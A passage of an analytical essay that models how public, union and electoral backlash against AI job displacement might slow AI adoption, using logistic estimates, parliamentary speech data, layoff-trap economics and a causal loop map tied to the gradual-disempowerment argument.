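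This criticism is partly fair. The paper discusses resistance and argues that it would fail, but doesn't estimate how much it might slow things down. Jedlička gives no estimate either. His main historical examples are the Luddites and the Swing rioters, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Both are good evidence that people will resist AI, but only the Swing riots suggest that resistance can slow a machine's adoption for years.

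### If displacement takes five years

If displacement rises over five years from 10% to 90% of the jobs AI can do, the logistic rate is 4.39/5, or about 0.88 a year. The table measures time from the point when 100 of 1,000 jobs have gone and shows how many are left when the reaction takes effect.

| Delay before the reaction | Jobs left if 10% to 90% takes 5 years | If it takes 15 years | If it takes 30 years |
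| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 789 | 870 | 886 |
| 3 years | 392 | 789 | 853 |
| 10 years | 1 | 325 | 675 |
| 17 years | 0 | 58 | 427 |

In the five-year case, a ten-year halt saves about 7,900 job-years if it begins after one year, but only about 14 if it begins after ten. The United States took roughly seventeen years to impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods.

Even a prompt reaction achieves less when displacement is fast. Permanently halving the rate of adoption from the 10% mark would save about 2,600 job-years, compared with about 7,700 in the earlier example, where the change took 14.6 years.

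Five years is an assumption, and it is short compared with Grubler's examples. But an employer can start using new software without waiting for new roads. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that online platforms already use algorithms to change pay, hiring and monitoring faster than workers can organise a response.

### Striking against a machine that can do the work

A strike hurts an employer by stopping work that only the strikers can do. Suppose its force equals the share of workers AI has displaced, who are angry, multiplied by the share of the work that still needs people. When AI has replaced 10% of the workers, the force is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It peaks at 0.25 when AI has replaced half of them and falls back to 0.09 at 90%, because nine times as many people are angry as at 10% but the remaining workers can stop only a tenth of the work.

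Real workplaces are less regular than this. The last tenth may be a step that all the other work depends on, and then the few people who do it can be as powerful as the minders of self-acting mules became. That power doesn't necessarily help people who have already lost their jobs, and it gives the employer a strong reason to automate that step next.

The same problem could arise with governments. A ruler who relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with automated weapons and surveillance would have much less to fear from a revolt.

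Workers who want limits on AI therefore do best to bargain while their employer still needs them, as the Hollywood unions did. Many companies need their staff to help adapt AI systems to the job, which also gives those workers leverage, though it may not last.

### Losses that nobody notices

People usually know when they have lost a job, even if they blame the wrong cause, but they may not know when they have lost influence. For example, a town council might start to rely on AI summaries of residents' letters without dismissing anyone, and residents might get faster and more helpful replies. If the summaries gradually shift the council's decisions away from what residents want, there will be no displaced workers to protest.

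Culture is an even harder case, because people may enjoy what replaces them. Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and carers and defend them, and others to feel that AI is taking away their freedom and resist it. He doesn't say which group will be larger.

AI researchers are well placed to raise the alarm, but may have reasons not to. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that leading AI companies have little interest in their researchers engaging deeply with the gradual disempowerment argument. People founded these companies out of concern about power and the technical risks of AI, and they made most of their plans for a good outcome when dealing with those risks seemed enough.

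### What voters can still do

The main reason to think an AI backlash could last longer than a strike is that people who lose their jobs keep their vote. Their strength in elections can therefore grow as displacement spreads.

However, votes slow displacement only if politicians use them to restrict AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to sort 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and checked a sample of its work against human judgements. They found 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The responses that speakers proposed divided as follows:

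| Response | Share of mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Investment in AI and support for adopting it | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

So far, politicians have mostly talked about speeding AI up. Only radical-left parties mainly favoured restricting it. Radical-right parties promoted AI much as the mainstream right did, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. A displaced worker who votes for such a party in anger may therefore help to bring more automation, which would make the loop reinforcing instead of balancing.

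Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same type. A party that wins power by promising restrictions might soften in office, though Chueri and Törnberg's comparison can't show that governing changes parties' views. Their data end before the American midterms, and parties can make speeches more easily than they can pass laws.

The vote itself could become less valuable. NOTUS's *Is AI Good for Democracy* suggests that voters may reward politicians who limit AI or punish it for taking jobs. It also warns that democracies become unstable when their economies are weak, so large enough job losses could end democracy.

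Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although the King has no say in how much people pay. But British monarchs lost their power in open conflict. Parliament executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. Voters may be just as unwilling to give up their power, if they can see who is taking it.

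### Numbers, buildings and early action

AI threatens more kinds of work than any machine the Luddites broke. According to Brookings' *We Should All Be Luddites*, terms of employment are eroding for workers in "white- and blue-collar jobs alike". Jedlička thinks highly skilled professionals may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers were. This is plausible for doctors and lawyers, who have professional bodies and licensing laws that already reserve some work for people. Most other office workers have no such protection, and few belong to a union.

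A large group has the votes to win elections but, if Mokyr is right, is often worse at organising than a small threatened trade. Jedlička also expects an opposing bloc to form among people whose living depends on AI companies. Many people will have interests on both sides. An accountant, for example, may fear for her job, use AI every day and own shares in AI companies through her pension.

Data centres give the public something to block, because they are large, fixed and few compared with the offices that use them. Barns with threshing machines gave protesters a similar physical target in 1830. But a threshing machine served one farm or a few neighbours, while a data centre can serve customers in another country. Existing data centres also keep working during a ban on new ones. If AI systems come to need less computing for each task, those centres could be used to replace more workers without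 any new construction.

The best evidence that the delay could be short is that some people, such as Hollywood's writers and actors, acted before they were displaced. Parliamentary discussion of AI and work also grew quickly before the effects on jobs were clear. Based on Chueri and Törnberg's figures, the subject accounted for about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 and nearly 0.6% in early 2026.

Jedlička builds a theory on this kind of anticipation. He uses "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops, possibly before it exists. He admits nobody can predict when this might happen. A revolt that governments suppress could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

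Early agreements such as the Hollywood contracts may look stronger than they are, because employers find it easy to give up things they don't need yet.

### Forecasts of failure and revolt

Transformer expects the economic backlash against AI to be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless", as it says the nineteenth-century backlash against automation was. Its main reason is that most people gain from a new technology. Legal AI may mean fewer openings for junior lawyers, for example, but everyone else gets cheaper legal advice. It adds that many graduates now complaining about AI barely cared about self-checkout machines or automated production lines, so they may find little sympathy from other workers.

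In *AI Is the Greatest Grievance Machine Ever*, Wooldridge (2026) predicts rebellions larger than any before unless the transition is handled properly. He expects AI to anger people by disrupting established ways of doing things, making a few people extremely rich and leaving workers and citizens feeling powerless. Both forecasts can be right, since a huge rebellion can still fail.

The best reply to Transformer, a reader's comment below the article, challenges its assumption that most people will gain. The comment argues that workers displaced by earlier machines still had abilities that other industries could use, whereas AI may also be able to do the new jobs. Cheaper legal advice would not make up for a lost salary. If enough people lose their salaries, the losers could outnumber the winners, which never happened in Transformer's historical cases.

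Transformer also concedes that the professionals who now feel threatened have far more influence over politics and the media than textile workers had. It expects the strongest opposition to the technologies that save the most labour. But larger savings also give employers more reason to persist.

Transformer is probably right that a backlash won't keep AI out permanently, but the delay that followed the Swing riots is evidence against the stronger claim that a backlash would be "fruitless."

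### Whether saving jobs would save influence

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people have influence because institutions need them. A worker can keep a job without being needed. Suppose a law makes an insurer keep 1,000 clerks after AI can do all their work. The clerks still earn wages, and each year the law delays their replacement counts as 1,000 job-years saved. But if they went on strike, the insurer would lose nothing. They would depend on legislators to keep the law in force, much as people on a state income depend on them to keep paying it.

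A rule preserves more influence if it gives someone the power to refuse. California requires a qualified professional to make the final decision to deny treatment, which gives that person a veto. The American dockworkers' contract keeps people on the cranes, so they can still stop a port. But a veto does little if a doctor has ten seconds to approve each case or is dismissed for refusing too often.

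Compensating displaced workers leaves the spread of AI largely unchanged. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why with a model in which displaced workers spend less, reducing every firm's income. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost spending. In an invented example with 20 firms, replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, while the worker's reduced spending lowers each firm's profits by $2,000, or $40,000 in total. The firm that replaced the worker still gains $28,000. If all 20 firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $30,000 but loses $40,000.

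Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because each firm does better by replacing the worker, whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason the Nottingham hosiers' agreements did. A 25% tax on profits would cut the gain from $28,000 to $21,000, so the firm would still replace the worker. A basic income would support the displaced worker without reducing what the firm saves on wages. A charge of more than $28,000 for each job replaced would make the replacement unprofitable, which is how the Tilly tax was meant to work.

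Compensation might still end the protests. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120% of it, and only about a quarter valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. Replacing wages in full would therefore satisfy many people, but most compensation for displaced workers has been far less generous.

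People who thought AI was likely to take their job were willing to accept less money to leave it. That could make it cheaper to buy off the workers who feel most threatened, although Jacobs points out that pessimists may both expect the worst and accept lower offers. Among people who expected AI to damage their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, company or status showed the sharpest rise in the belief that the political system is rigged. Payment alone might not remove that anger. The offers were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the money were real.

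Slower displacement could also protect people's influence by giving them time to find better safeguards. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical essay, argues that a gradual danger is easier to deal with than a sudden one because people can study it as it develops and use AI to help them respond. But people may understand the problem better each year while having less power to act on it. The extra time helps only if they use it to create protections that will still work when nobody needs their labour.

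The essay also doubts that everyone would lose power. Because people would still own capital and hold public office, its author thinks power would more probably concentrate in the hands of business leaders, officials and owners. Assuming that developers learn to make AI do what people intend, the author guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If power did concentrate, a backlash would have identifiable opponents who could make concessions, but most people would lose about as much leverage as they would if all humans lost power.

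Slowing job losses would do little to stop people from losing influence in other ways. Even while employment is high, a government can come to rely on AI advice, and AI can produce most of what people watch and read. Protecting jobs helps most against the economic part of gradual disempowerment, and helps with the rest mainly by keeping the state dependent on taxpayers for longer.

### Putting the loop on a causal map

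*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart that could be extended to include backlash. In it, capable AI leads to widespread use, then to the loss of viable jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Backlash should be an arrow from lost jobs back to the use of AI. It should start there rather than at poverty because people often protest well before they are destitute. A second arrow should start at expected job losses, since the Hollywood unions acted on those.

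Besides the balancing loop of backlash, the map needs a separate loop for the loss of leverage:

displacement →(−) bargaining power →(+) organised action →(+) cost of adopting AI →(−) adoption →(+) displacement

The second loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. As AI displaces more people, workers become less able to resist the next round of displacement. A map with only the first loop makes backlash look more dependable than it is, while a map with only the second leaves out the period when workers are angry and still powerful.

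Each kind of backlash also needs its own delay, because they take very different lengths of time and fail for different reasons:

| Kind of backlash | Delay to assume | Where it is most likely to break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes and union contracts | Months if a contract is about to expire, up to several years if not | Few workers have a union, and AI can do the strikers' work |
| Elections and national laws | Two years to well over a decade | Voters blame something else, or the winning party promotes AI |
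| Opposition to data centres | About three years, judging by the American experience | Companies use computing elsewhere and drop the least valuable uses first |
| Resistance to lost influence in government and culture | Unknown | Few people notice the loss |

On the map, compensation should have an arrow reducing grievance but none going directly to adoption. Strikes should also have the second path described at the start, which runs through the cost of labour.

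The loop's strength is the hardest value to choose because nobody has measured it for AI. A cautious starting guess is that backlash slows adoption by 10%, with a range from speeding it up by 5% to halving its speed. In the five-year case, slowing adoption by 10% once 100 of 1,000 jobs have gone would save about 290 job-years, or roughly four months for each remaining job. Halving the speed would save nine times as much. If the map's main conclusion changes within that range, the mapmaker should report both results. The American film and dock contracts expire in 2030, and employers' demands then should help narrow the range.
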